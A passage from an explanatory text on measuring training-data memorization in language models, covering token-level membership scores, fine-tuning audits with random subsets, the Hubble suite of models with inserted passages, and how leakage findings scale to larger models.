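Averaging the loss over a whole passage can also hide memorization of a short, sensitive part. Suppose a 100-token record contains a five-token account number. If training on the record lowers the loss by 3 on each of those five tokens and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls by only 0.15. Another record whose loss falls by 0.2 on every token looks more exposed, although the model has barely memorized its account number.

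Tao and Shokri therefore treat each token as a separate prediction. A passage of k tokens gives k − 1 predictions, because the first token has no preceding text. They adapt RMIA to calculate a membership score for each:

token score = ln(p_target / p_reference) + KL(reference probabilities, target probabilities)

In the first term, p_target is the target's probability for the correct token and p_reference is the shadow models' average probability for it. The second term is the KL divergence between the shadow models' average probabilities and the target's, over all possible next tokens. For example, with three possible tokens, the first of which is correct, average shadow probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and target probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 give a score of 1.10 + 0.33 = 1.43. The other possible tokens replace the separate comparison examples that RMIA normally needs.

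Researchers tested the design on GPT-2 models fine-tuned on a dataset with labels for private information. A passage's overall score correlated only weakly with the scores of its private tokens. In the passages with the highest overall scores, the models had mostly memorized tokens that were not private.

A tester with IN and OUT models can make the same distinction without further training by saving every token's loss and comparing the IN and OUT losses for the account number alone. It is best to choose the private tokens before looking at the results, because a pool of a million passages has hundreds of millions of tokens and some will appear exposed by chance. Tao and Shokri's method also assumes that the user knows which tokens are sensitive.

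### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is often the most practical stage for using random subsets with a large language model. The tester starts every run from the same pretrained model and varies only which fine-tuning records are included, so the expensive pretraining isn't repeated. Fine-tuning datasets are also often small, and developers may train on them several times. These conditions greatly increased leakage in the pretraining experiments.

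Comparing a record's loss before and after fine-tuning takes less compute than training a separate OUT model, but the original pretrained model is not a proper OUT model because it has not trained on any of the other fine-tuning records. Suppose a medical note has a loss of 3.0 before fine-tuning, 2.2 after fine-tuning on other notes, and 2.0 after fine-tuning on those notes and this one. The loss falls by 1.0, but only 0.2 of that comes from including this note. The rest comes from learning how medical notes are usually written.

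Training models on random subsets of the fine-tuning data measures the 0.2 directly. It does not measure leakage from the pretraining data, because every model in the experiment shares that data. If a note was already in the pretraining data, the experiment measures only the effect of training on it again.

### Inserting text at random before pretraining

For pretraining data, a developer can flip a coin for each candidate passage to decide whether to add it to an otherwise fixed dataset. The excluded passages are then a fair set of non-members, so the developer can estimate the average effect of inclusion by comparing many passages in a single model instead of training many models. The developer can also train a matching model without any of the inserted passages to get a baseline for each one, but one pair of runs cannot separate the effect on a single passage from the randomness of training.

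*Hubble* (2025) describes a suite of language models for studying memorization in this way. The eight models in its main experiment cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens), and training with or without inserted passages. The passages represent copyrighted text, private information and test questions. The main aim is to establish that memorization weakens as the same text becomes a smaller share of the training data, an effect called dilution.

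Additional models isolate the effects of individual factors. Three 1-billion-parameter models are each trained with only one kind of inserted text, to check whether the different kinds interfere with each other. Six more are trained on the insertions only during a particular half or quarter of training, which can test whether models forget passages from early in training, as the results of Hayes and colleagues suggest. Two others have half or twice as many layers but roughly the same number of parameters.

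Runs as large as those in the suite take too much computation for anyone to repeat them 128 times. Training the 8-billion-parameter model once on 500 billion tokens takes nearly 200 times as much computation as training one of Hayes and colleagues' largest models, which is more than training all 128 shadow models at that size.

### Models much larger than a billion parameters

The AUC of 0.553 at about 1 billion parameters does not predict how much a model with hundreds of billions would leak. The AUC rose and fell across model sizes, and the experiments found some factors that increase leakage and others that reduce it. Larger models leaked more when the amount of text was fixed. Training on more text may dilute each passage, but developers may also repeat sources they consider valuable, and training for just two epochs sharply raised leakage in small models.

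Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting. This is a reasonable guide for attacks that use a passage's average loss, but not a strict limit. LiRA is the best test only for the score it uses, and a token-level score may contain information that the average discards. The bound also does not apply to models trained on different data or for more epochs.

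A few passages could be highly exposed even if the average AUC is near 0.5, as was true of patients in the medical audits. Finding them would take more models than Hayes and colleagues used for each size. With 128 models, the highest AUC among 100 million passages that leak nothing would be near 0.8 by chance.

The most direct evidence for a much larger model would come from inserting passages at random into its own pretraining data, some once and others several times. Smaller models trained on random halves can help choose those passages, but their rankings may not match the larger model's. Similarly, in the image experiments by Pradhan and colleagues, shadow models built on a different pretrained network were a poor guide to the target.
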